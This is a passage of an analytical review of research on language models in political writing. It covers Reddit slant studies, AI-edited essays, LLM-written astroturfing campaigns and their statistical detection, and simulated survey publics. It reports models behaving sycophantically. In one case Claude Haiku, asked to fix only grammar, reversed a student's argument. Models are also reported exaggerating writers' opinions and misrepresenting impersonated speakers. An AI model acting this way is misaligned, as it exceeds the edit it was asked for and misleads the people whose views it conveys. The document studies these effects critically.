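Relative to the previous year, liberal authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after ChatGPT's release, and conservative authors' comments became 0.0026 more conservative. Both shifts are less than a tenth of the standard deviation of slant, which is 0.035. Wang and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that "liberals became more liberal, and conservatives more conservative", but in the August 2026 revision they make this claim only about their comments. They calculate that a shift of this size would move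 a camp's median comment into its most partisan 30%. So many comments contain no partisan phrases that the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of slant are all zero, which means a tiny change can move a comment past a large share of the others.

The shift was about four times as large among less active authors (those outside the top 10% by number of comments). Their comments were also about three words longer than in the previous year and more predictable to a language model. The researchers took this as a sign that these authors were using ChatGPT.

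### A problem with the comparison year

The results look different when the two years are examined separately. The table, calculated from the study's published coefficients, shows how the same authors' average slant differed from its level in September to November 2021. Positive numbers mean a more conservative slant.

| Period | Used to label authors? | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|---|
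| September–November 2021 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | Almost none of it | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | No | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 (after ChatGPT) | No | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

The political slant of comments barely changed when ChatGPT came out. Liberal authors' comments shifted left by 0.0001 and conservative authors' by 0.0003. Nearly all of the reported effect comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre.

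The most likely reason is how the study labelled authors. Suppose someone posted four comments in the second half of 2021, and one mentioned gun violence. The study labels this person liberal, and their comments from those months look liberal because the label was based on them. If the phrase doesn't come up again that winter, the person's average drifts back towards zero, an effect called regression to the mean. This happened in the comparison year because the labelling period ended on December 1, 2021, one day after the cutoff date. Subtracting that drift from a year in which little changed makes authors appear to have moved towards the extremes.

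This also explains why the effect was concentrated among less active authors. A label based on a few comments depends more on chance than one based on hundreds, so these authors' averages should drift back further. After ChatGPT's release, the slant of less active authors changed by only 0.0002 among liberals and 0.0001 among conservatives.

The evidence that these authors used ChatGPT has a similar problem. Less active liberals' comments became 3.2 words shorter in the comparison winter and stayed almost the same length after ChatGPT's release. Longer comments have more room for a partisan phrase, so choosing authors who had used such phrases in 2021 probably favoured those who were writing unusually long comments then. On the study's measure of how human a text seems, less active authors in both camps scored slightly higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

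Wang and colleagues ran falsification tests, repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on another date. Moving the release back by a year made liberal authors' comments appear to shift 0.0033 to the right and conservative authors' 0.0030 to the left. Moving it back by six months gave shifts of 0.0036 and 0.0020 in the same directions. The researchers concluded that no existing trend towards polarization could explain their result. But a sound method should have found almost no effect on dates when nothing happened, and these false effects are about as large as the effect they found for the actual release date.

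The labelling period can account for these results. Moving the cutoff date back a year puts that period in the supposed ChatGPT year instead of the comparison year, which reverses the sign. Moving it back only six months makes the labelling period begin just after the cutoff in the comparison year, which also reverses the sign. When the researchers used the date of the 2022 midterm elections, both halves of the comparison period fell inside the labelling period, and the estimated shifts were below 0.001.

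False effects of this size are a known danger in research on ChatGPT's release. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared post counts across types of Reddit communities. They repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that the counts were already diverging at rates comparable to the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. A simple check for r/politics would be to label authors using only their comments from June to August 2021, which fall outside both six-month periods.

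### The fall in hostility

The study's finding about tone doesn't have this flaw, because the researchers didn't select authors by how hostile they were. Hostility hardly changed in the comparison winter and fell after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the previous year, it fell by about 0.004 in both camps, or 3% of a standard deviation. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers equate this drop in toxicity with moving a median comment to the 20th percentile, but the median toxicity is only 0.003, so here too a tiny change can move a comment past many others.

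ChatGPT could have caused a decline this small by removing all the toxicity from about one typical comment in 90, which would have lowered the average by 0.002. The midterm elections on November 8, 2022 could also have caused it. Arguments may have been unusually heated before the vote and calmer afterwards, and 2021 had no comparable national election. The published falsification tests cover only slant, so they don't address this possibility.

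Hostility also fell in comments the researchers classified as human. They suggest that polite generated comments encouraged people to be more polite, but the end of an election campaign would have affected the human comments too.

### Partisan vocabulary and opinion

Even a real shift in slant wouldn't show that anyone's opinions had changed, because the measure counts phrases. Suppose a liberal who used to write "they keep shooting up schools" starts using ChatGPT, which changes this to "we must address gun violence". The new comment scores as more liberal although the opinion is the same. A conservative's complaint that "filling the truck costs a fortune" could similarly become a comment about "high gas prices". A liberal who attacks "voter ID laws" can even score as more conservative, because the measure counts that phrase as conservative.

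Wang and colleagues don't rule out this explanation. They compared their phrase count with scores from seven other programs that estimate political leaning. All seven sets of scores correlated with the phrase count more than chance would predict, but none explained more than 0.1% of its variation. The researchers describe the measures as broadly consistent, but with 6.9 million comments, even a negligible relationship is statistically significant. They have scores from all seven programs for every comment, so they could check whether any of those scores also shifted after ChatGPT's release.

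### Which comments had help?

To explain how ChatGPT might polarize discussion, the researchers compared comments that probably had a model's help with comments that probably didn't. They used a detector OpenAI built for GPT-2 text, and counted the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as assisted. This rule labels 30% of comments as assisted however many people used a model, so it would do the same for comments from 2015, before ChatGPT existed.

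The scores look unreliable. The median comment had a 16.5% probability of being human, although three of the study's four periods came before ChatGPT. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) applied what appears to be the same detector to 59,947 other Reddit posts and flagged only 1.7% as generated. Short comments may partly explain the difference, since the median in r/politics was 21 words. The r/politics study also quotes a comment that its writer openly credited to ChatGPT, which scored 13%. A quarter of all comments scored below 1%, so the cutoff for the lowest 30% is probably well under 13%, in which case the study would have counted this comment as human.

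In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) used a different detector on Reddit comments of at least 250 tokens from 2022 to 2024. They identified at most 1.28% of r/politics comments as generated in any month. They set a strict threshold and excluded short comments, so the true share could be higher. But the difference between 1% and 30% is large enough that people probably wrote most of the "assisted" comments themselves.

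This weakens the study's most interesting finding, that assisted replies shifted from the writer's usual slant towards that of the post they answered. They therefore sounded more partisan when answering someone from the same camp and more moderate when answering an opponent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the text it receives. This is plausible because a person who pastes in a post and asks for a reply gives the model little else to work from.

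But the comments with low human scores were also longer, and a long reply has more room to quote or restate phrases from the original post. The researchers report similar results with cutoffs of 10% and 50%, as one might expect if the score sorted comments by style. Repeating the analysis on replies from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would help separate these explanations. If low-scoring replies echoed posts just as much then, the model could not be the cause.

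The first three months after ChatGPT's release may also have been too early to find much assisted political writing. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracked the em dash, a possible sign of a model's help, in 146,239 press releases from congressional offices. The dash's frequency stayed flat through 2024 and rose in 2025. Punctuation habits can change for other reasons, but the timing suggests that assisted writing would be easier to find in later posts.

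### Essays written and edited with a model

Experiments avoid having to guess who had a model's help. For the essays on money and happiness in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 of the 100 participants, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55 people, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves or didn't use the model, and 27 relied on it heavily. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among the 27 heavy users than among the 45 people without access. This is a relative difference, such as 51% compared with 30%.

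Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, so some of the extra neutrality may reflect their own views. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though the difference would probably be smaller. A balanced answer is also more natural for this question than for most political questions, since many people think money helps up to a point.

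The heavy users' essays had more nouns, fewer pronouns and a third more adjectives than those of people without access to a model. They relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience, which often supplies specific details. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with the results as people who wrote alone.

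In the other part of the study, Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions of the 2021 essays about self-driving cars with the students' own revisions. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, they used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. Even when told to make minimal edits, they used at least 40% more adjectives and 31% fewer pronouns.

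The paper describes emotional words as roughly doubling, but its figures for general revisions are smaller, at 37% to 54% for positive words and 24% to 38% for negative ones.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku was asked to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

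In the main version of this test, the models also received an expert's comments on the draft. These often asked for better evidence or reasoning, so some changes beyond grammar may have been attempts to follow them. The researchers found changes in meaning without the comments too, but the software they used to measure these changes can also register differences in style. Their examples of reversed and weakened arguments show that grammar edits can change a writer's position, but the researchers don't report how often this happened.

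### Assisting and impersonating

The neutral essays seem to conflict with the one-sided replies that models wrote when imitating users of X. A larger experiment on political writing contradicts half of one possible explanation, which is that models tone down people's opinions when they assist and overstate them when they play a partisan. The explanation is appealing because an assistant has reasons to be cautious and a model told to write as a Republican has to sound like one.

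In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Participants rated their agreement with each proposal from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a version that the participant could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had written some of them.

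Readers thought the writers of the assisted paragraphs had more extreme political opinions (+4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and were more confident (+7.8). They also perceived less anger (−3.7) and more hope (+9.1). They found the assisted paragraphs much more informative (+23.4), which is hard to explain if the models simply removed detail, although a paragraph can seem informative because it contains several general arguments.

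The results of the two experiments are compatible if the effect depends on what the writer gives the model. A chatbot can discuss both sides when asked whether money leads to happiness, but it has a side to argue when told that a person supports a proposal and why. Röttger and colleagues suspect that preference training causes the added confidence.

Assisted paragraphs were also closer to the writers' own when the model had more of the writer's text. Across 20 ratings, including confidence and clarity, the average difference was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating, 10.2 when it had the list of reasons, 6.0 when it had a full paragraph to "improve" and 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite". A model given only a number must invent most of the argument, much as it does when it imitates a voter from a party label. But opinions seemed most exaggerated when the model had the list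 of reasons, so more information doesn't always reduce exaggeration.

Writers did little to correct these changes, editing only 23% of the generated paragraphs, usually slightly. They preferred the assisted version to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to best match the writer's position reduced the exaggeration to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the assisted version fell from 59% to 49%.

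A model's help may tone down hostility in political writing. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), Chen and Chen had four open models polish messages, then measured how well a classifier could still recover people's ratings of the originals. For every 10% of a message's words that a model replaced, the classifier lost 9.7% of its ability to rank messages by toxicity, but less than 1% for topic and for whether the sentiment was positive or negative. For example, Llama 3.1 8B changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the complaint but removes the contempt.

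Llama's rewrites replaced 36% of the words and kept 42% of the information about toxicity, while Qwen3 14B's replaced 10% and kept nearly all of it. The models were small, and the toxic messages were online comments on many subjects, so the figures may not apply to political posts polished by a leading chatbot.

An assistant can also steer what people write about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) compared essays from 1,290 writing sessions in which people wrote with an assistant set up to make positive suggestions, with one set up to make critical suggestions, or alone. The two assistants led people to different topics, and people using either one covered a narrower range than those writing alone.

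Impersonation varies too. DeepSeek V3's replies were much more partisan when the prompt included a user's tweets than when it gave only the user's political leaning. Assistance tends to soften hostility and make writers sound more alike, but it can weaken or strengthen the opinion they express. Impersonation can add both partisanship and hostility, especially when the prompt supplies partisan material. The evidence therefore supports a narrower contrast between the two than flattening opinions versus overstating them.

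No study has compared the two tasks directly. Researchers could ask several hundred Democrats and Republicans to write about the same event, then have one model polish each post, expand the writer's notes into a post, and write a post from the party label alone. Readers would rate each version for anger and strength of opinion, and software would count its names and slogans. If the narrower contrast is right, the polished posts and those written from notes should both be calmer than the originals, but the polished posts should be equally partisan and the ones from notes more so.

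## Fake grassroots campaigns: persuasion and detection

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. It is much older than language models, but models make the posts cheaper to write. A campaign whose posts read like caricatures would be harmless only if readers noticed the wording, the wording made the posts less persuasive, and the campaign needed to persuade people to have an effect.

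### What documented campaigns posted

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a more recent campaign in the Philippines, which OpenAI linked to a local marketing company. The operators used ChatGPT to write thousands of comments for TikTok and Facebook, typically ten words or fewer. Most praised President Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, whom some of the comments called "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*. Most of the comments OpenAI found had no replies, likes or shares, and the rest had only single-digit numbers of them. The campaign posted several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under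 one news report on Facebook.

Another campaign in the same report involved a much smaller discussion. Operators promoting China's interests posted a TikTok video that made a false sexual allegation against a Pakistani activist. They generated 220 comments in English and Urdu to simulate a reaction. TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video, so a model had probably written most of the comments visitors saw.

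OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes posts that depart from the pattern of vague ideological language. Accounts that probably originated in China posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills. The people running the accounts linked to real news stories and drew on a regional newspaper's report about capacity auctions, in which a power grid operator pays in advance for future supply. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond its own accounts.

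These reports give examples of posts but don't count how often words appear across them, so they can't show whether the posts as a group were stereotyped. They also cover only campaigns that used OpenAI's models and that OpenAI caught. Campaigns that avoided detection or used another company's model could have been more successful.

### Do readers notice?

Herbold and colleagues tested whether people could recognise imitations of public figures. They collected 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures had given on *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme. GPT-4 Turbo then answered the same questions while impersonating each person, using the first paragraph of that person's Wikipedia article. The researchers recruited 948 British adults to judge the answers, without telling them that a model had written some.

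People who saw one answer at a time rated the generated answers as more authentic than the real ones. Herbold and colleagues report an effect size of 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every difference favours the same side. When people saw real and generated answers side by side, the effect fell to 0.28, still in favour of the generated answers.

The generated answers contained many more nominalisations than the real ones, repeated more words from the question and rarely used phrases such as "I think". A detection program classified 89% of the answers correctly. Readers must have missed these differences or not seen them as signs of a fake. Of the 248 participants who left a comment after learning the truth, only seven said the answers' coherence had made them suspicious.

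The setting may have favoured the model, because the real speakers were answering live on television and some avoided the question. The researchers examined 50 pairs of answers that readers had judged to differ in content. In 14 pairs only the model answered the question, and in two only the speaker did. If readers share the model's stereotypes, an exaggerated answer could also seem more authentic than a real one, but the study didn't measure exaggeration.

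In 13 of the 50 pairs, the model took a different position from the real speaker. Herbold and colleagues estimate from this that about 13% of all generated answers misrepresented the speaker's position.

In Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues' *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), people rated the credibility of replies to Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Replies from the best of four model versions averaged 3.87, and human replies averaged 3.71. The study had only 16 raters and ten test comments, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that readers recognized the generated replies as machine-written.

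In both studies, people judged too few texts on each question to notice repeated phrases, but few people outside the studies read hundreds of comments about one event either.

### Does stereotyped wording persuade less?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared stereotyped and ordinary wording while keeping the argument the same. Indirect evidence gives little reason to expect stereotyped wording to be much less persuasive. The charity appeals that Caffier and colleagues generated with AI were more emotional and moralising than those written by people, but they raised slightly more money. *Generative propaganda* (2025) examined a website with ties to Russia that had started using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and they remained persuasive in a survey experiment.

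Models can also be persuasive in political debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people debated either another person or GPT-4, which in some cases had demographic information about its opponent. One analysis included human opponents only if they already held the view they argued for. In that analysis, the odds of agreeing with the opponent were 123% higher for GPT-4 with demographic information than for humans, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6% to 367%. This result is only weak evidence of how persuasive fake comments are, because a debater can respond to objections, unlike a ten-word comment.

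In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a fake grassroots campaign. They took messages from two real disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 American election and one about COVID-19. Each of the 1,200 participants saw either posts that repeated a campaign message word for word, versions that ChatGPT had reworded, or unrelated control posts.

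Neither the copied nor the reworded campaign posts significantly increased belief in the false claims overall. The reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29). The increase was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it was only just significant (p = 0.046). Participants were about equally likely to see the copied and reworded posts as attempts to persuade them. Most participants started with little belief in these well-known claims, so posts about an unfamiliar local dispute might have a larger effect.

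### Volume and the appearance of agreement

A campaign can change what people think others believe without changing their own beliefs. In the same experiment, reworded posts increased participants' estimates of how widely others accepted the broader false story. The increase was 1.7 points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). Copied posts increased the estimates by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The 0.5-point difference between the two was also well within the range of chance, so these results don't show that reworded posts work better.

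The number of comments may also influence officials. In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area considered charging fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan, an unusually high number according to what its spokesperson told Canary Media, and the board rejected the plan 7 to 5. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

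The article's evidence doesn't fully support its headline. The investigation couldn't establish how the campaign used AI, and the consultant who ran it says that CiviClick made it easy for residents to contact the board. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing about their messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The board also had other reasons to reject the plan, including a federal prosecutor's warning of a legal challenge. If the comments did influence the vote, it was probably because there were so many of them. Stereotyped wording would have mattered only if someone had read enough of the comments to notice it.

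*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why agencies' public comment systems are vulnerable to fake campaigns. The effort of writing to an agency used to keep the number of comments manageable. Models remove most of that effort, but many agencies must still process every comment. A flood of polite, relevant comments could therefore crowd out real ones without persuading anyone. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

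Posting in bulk on social media doesn't guarantee an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operator linked to a Russian network who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of a model to write the tweets. Six tweets are a small sample, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain such a gap.

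One of the most successful campaigns OpenAI has reported relied little on generated posts. In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America 5 on the Breakout Scale, its first rating at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The scale runs from 1 for the least impact to 6 for the most, and OpenAI rated the Philippine comments 2. The Russian campaign's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. They also ran a fake research centre, and much of its published work came from local employees who apparently didn't know about its Russian connections, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

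Many of these campaigns may have done little harm, probably because most of the generated comments and posts reached few people, not because of their wording. Stereotyped posts could still do harm if they came from a popular account, filled a small discussion or added to a count that officials relied on.

### Detecting a campaign from many posts

Stock phrases that readers overlook can still help investigators. Suppose "silencing our voices" appears in 6% of generated posts about a polling place and 2% of posts by people, and that a model wrote 5% of all the posts. Among 10,000 posts, 500 are generated, and 30 of those contain the phrase. The other 9,500 are by people, and 190 of those contain it. The probability that a post with the phrase is generated is therefore:

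30 / (30 + 190) = 0.136, or about 14%

Anyone who treated the phrase as proof would wrongly accuse 190 people and miss 470 of the 500 generated posts. Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many human posts. If the program from the *Question Time* study correctly classified 89% of both generated and human posts, only about 30% of the posts it flagged would be generated. Social media posts may also be harder to classify, since the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested performed poorly on the reworded posts.

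The phrase is much more useful for judging a group of posts than a single post. Suppose an investigator finds 1,000 posts that all link to the same new website. If they were typical posts by people, about 20 would contain the phrase, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If a model wrote them all, about 60 would. The probability of finding 60 or more in 1,000 independent human posts is less than one in a trillion. This comparison is valid only if the investigator chose the posts for a reason unrelated to the phrase, because a search for the phrase would return only posts that contain it.

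The signal weakens quickly when generated posts are mixed with human ones. If 5% of all the posts are generated, the phrase appears in 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.2% of them, barely more than the human rate of 2%. The number of posts needed to detect the difference is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(h(1 − h)) + 0.84 × √(m(1 − m))]² / (m − h)²

Here h is the human rate and m is the rate in the mixed collection. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes that the human rate is exactly 2%.

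| Share of posts that are generated | Share containing the phrase | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 140 |
| 50% | 4% | 480 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 2,700 |
| 5% | 2.2% | 40,000 |
| 1% | 2.04% | 970,000 |

If the investigator has to estimate the human rate from a second collection, a 5% share requires about 81,000 posts in each.

The same invented rates can be applied to the two campaigns from OpenAI's 2025 report. If a model wrote all 199 comments under the TikTok video, about 12 should contain the phrase, compared with about 4 if people wrote them. With human writers, 12 or more would contain it by chance less than once in a thousand times. If 400 of the 23,000 comments on the Facebook report were generated, detecting that share from the overall rate would take more than 300,000 comments, over ten times as many as the report received. An investigator would first need another way to separate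 the suspicious accounts from the rest.

### What can make the count misleading

These calculations require the rate at which people use the phrase, which nobody knows exactly for a new event. If the true human rate is 2.2% instead of 2%, a discussion with no generated posts will look like one in which 5% are generated. Collecting more posts doesn't help, because it only makes the 2.2% measurement more precise. Posts from before ChatGPT could provide a human rate for general vocabulary, but not for a new slogan.

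The calculations also treat posts as independent, although people copy each other. Suppose people wrote 50 different texts and 20 supporters pasted each one, producing the 1,000 posts. At the 2% rate, one text on average would contain the phrase, giving 20 posts. If three texts contained it, there would be 60 posts, the number expected from the model. But three or more of the human texts would contain it about 8% of the time, so 60 posts would be only weak evidence that the model wrote them. Counting each distinct text once avoids this error, but it also discards repetition that may be a sign of coordination.

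A phrase that identifies one model may not identify another. In the X study by Nudo and colleagues, some models used hashtags far more often than others. These habits can also change with a new version of the model or a different subject. Toxicity scores, for instance, varied across the nine events. An investigator who searches for phrases typical of last year's models may therefore find none, even if every text in the collection was generated.

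People may also adopt phrases from generated text, or use a model to edit their own posts. If this raised the share of human posts containing the phrase from 2% to 3%, the probability that a post with the phrase was generated would fall from 14% to about 10%. About 30 of every thousand human posts would then contain the phrase, instead of 20. An investigator who still assumed a rate of 2% would find this excess statistically significant in a sample of a thousand, and could wrongly accuse the people who wrote the posts of being a fake campaign.

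Activists are the most likely to be falsely accused, because many of them write in slogans on purpose. A high count of such language would show that an organisation's members aren't a random sample of the public, but not that a model wrote their posts. A fair comparison would use earlier posts by the same organisation or by similar groups.

Combining several phrases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 5% of posts were generated, and three phrases were each three times as common in those posts and occurred independently, a post with all three would have a 59% probability of being generated. But a post that contains "silencing our voices" is also more likely to contain "stand up for justice", whether a person or a model wrote it, so this calculation would overstate the case against people who write this way.

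Even perfect detection of generated text wouldn't identify every fake campaign, because a consultant could write complaints by hand and send them under residents' names without permission. It would also flag messages that express real opinions, such as a complaint about furnace fees that a Los Angeles resident asked a model to write, then read and sent. Wording alone can't reliably show whether a message expresses its supposed sender's opinion, but investigators can find out by asking the supposed senders, if enough of them reply.

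## Simulated publics and beliefs about opponents

Generated posts can distort politics without deceiving anyone. Researchers, campaigns and journalists also use them openly in place of real people, for example to test a message, forecast the reaction to a proposal or train a classifier to recognise political views. *Ideology and Policy Preferences in Synthetic Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a reporter at *The Atlantic* who had ChatGPT answer as different types of voter. Its "40-year-old conservative man from rural Ohio" was vividly partisan. If real conservatives in Ohio are less partisan, anyone who relies on such answers will misjudge these voters.

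### A compromise that fails only in the simulation

Suppose the county board proposes to keep the Elm Street polling place open on Election Day but not for early voting. Among residents, 26% want it fully open, 26% want it closed and 48% are in between. A model simulates the residents with only 8% in between and the rest split evenly. These shares of moderates come from the X study, where 48% of people's replies and 8% of DeepSeek V3's replies were neutral.

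Suppose also that 85% of moderates and 30% of each camp would accept the compromise, and that moderates would split evenly if the only choice were to keep the site or close it.

| | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Want it fully open | 26% | 46% |
| In between | 48% | 8% |
| Want it closed | 26% | 46% |
| Would vote to close it | 50% | 50% |
| Would accept the compromise | 56% | 34% |

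The simulation predicts the vote to close the site exactly, so a board member who checked it on that question would trust it. But it wrongly predicts that a popular compromise will fail. The error of 22 points is the missing share of moderates (40 points) multiplied by the difference in support between moderates and the two camps (55 points). The missing moderates cause no error on questions where they would answer like the average of the two camps.

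Classifiers trained on generated posts can fail for a similar reason. A classifier trained to recognise Democrats from DeepSeek's imitations would probably rely on hashtags, which few of the real replies contained.

### Reddit users who rarely dissent

A simulation can also leave out people who disagree with those around them. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, had GPT-4 imitate 487 members of two Reddit forums from the 2016 presidential campaign, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton. They removed real comments from discussions and asked the model to replace them, giving it the discussion so far and the user's comments from 2015. In other versions, the model received either no history or an invented comment strongly for or against the forum's candidate.

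About 11% of the user histories in the Clinton forum and 22% in the Trump forum opposed the forum's own candidate. When GPT-4 imitated these users, this opposition almost disappeared. An invented supportive comment led it to back the candidate more than half the time, but an invented hostile one led it to oppose the candidate less than 30% of the time. A campaign that tested a message on this simulated forum would probably hear too few objections.

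The size of the loss is uncertain. The real comments that GPT-4 was replacing were much more neutral than the users' histories, so the histories are a demanding standard. GPT-4 also did the labelling and may have missed sarcastic dissent. The discussions took place before Trump became president, but the invented comments about him praised or attacked his time in office, which may have made those comments harder for the model to use.

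Cirulli and colleagues found the generated comments hard to recognise by eye, though they ran no formal test with readers. But when they averaged the numerical representations of each user's comments, a simple classifier correctly identified about 99% of the real users in each forum. Averaging makes this easier than judging a single comment, and the result doesn't show whether the differences between real and generated comments matter for a particular forecast.

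### A social network without people

Simulated users may also change once they start talking to each other. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied Chirper, a social network whose users are all language models. They collected 7 million English posts by about 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents began with a short description of their personality, then chose what to post and whom to follow. Over time, their posts became less like their descriptions and more like the posts of the agents they were connected to. A simulation that starts with a carefully chosen sample of voters may therefore stop resembling that sample as the agents interact.

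The researchers selected 168,591 Chirper posts that contained at least one of 253 political terms. GPT-4o mini, with human help on close cases, labelled 42,627 of them liberal, 16,548 conservative and 7,106 moderate. The rest had no clear leaning. Only 11% of the labelled posts were moderate, but some posts by moderates may be among the unclear ones.

Hashemi and Macy present the liberal and conservative vocabularies as word clouds and charts of the most common hashtags. They also report that conservative posts were angrier and more toxic, and liberal posts more joyful. Without matching human posts for comparison, neither the vocabulary nor the tone can show whether the agents exaggerated the way liberals and conservatives talk.

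The study does compare whom the agents follow with whom people follow. On a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (completely one-sided), the agents scored 0.78, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks. But 1,678 of the 1,988 agents in this analysis were liberal. If an agent followed others at random, about 84.4% of those it followed would be liberal, and it would score 2 × (0.844 − 0.5), or about 0.69. Most of the apparent polarization may therefore come from the shortage of conservatives.

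### Exaggerated ideology in South Korea

Simulated survey answers are easier to check than posts, because real people have answered the same questions. Lee and colleagues used a March 2024 survey of 2,000 South Koreans about labour policy. They had GPT-4o answer ten of its questions as 3,500 invented people, each described by age, gender, education and political orientation. The table shows the percentage who agreed with three statements, with the real figure before the simulated one. The last row, calculated from the published figures, weights the simulated groups by their size in the survey.

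| Respondents | Minimum wage rises increased incomes | Dismissal rules should be eased | The retirement age should rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 41 / 100 | 41 / 0 | 79 / 100 |
| Somewhat liberal | 48 / 96 | 39 / 9 | 78 / 98 |
| Moderate | 34 / 81 | 48 / 42 | 79 / 85 |
| Somewhat conservative | 22 / 21 | 54 / 85 | 73 / 8 |
| Very conservative | 25 / 3 | 49 / 99 | 88 / 0 |
| Everyone | 34 / 71 | 47 / 44 | 78 / 70 |

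On dismissal rules, the simulated total is within three points of the real one because large errors among liberals and conservatives cancel out. On the retirement age, most Koreans of every political orientation agreed, but the simulation shows them sharply divided by ideology. The very liberal and very conservative groups each had fewer than 50 real respondents, so the 402 somewhat conservative respondents provide firmer evidence. The simulation underestimated their support by 65 points.

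The exaggeration appears no less severe on questions that divide Koreans less, although Lee and colleagues describe it as milder there. Across the five groups, the average error was 33 points on the three less divisive questions they compare in detail and 29 points on three about the minimum wage. They also report a separate statistical test that found an adequate match for conservatives on the retirement age. The percentages contradict that finding, so one of the two results must be wrong.

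The researchers suggest that the model applied American ideas of left and right to Korean politics. The prompts could also have contributed, since they listed only four traits for each person, including political orientation.

### When a simulation is good enough

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the case for simulation to research in which models given people's demographic details reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys. Such averages may be enough to choose between two slogans, even if the model overstates support for both, as long as it does so by about the same amount. They are much riskier for a forecast that depends on how opinions vary within a party or on the views of a small group.

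Researchers can also correct a simulation if they ask some real people the same question:

corrected estimate = simulated average for everyone + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed

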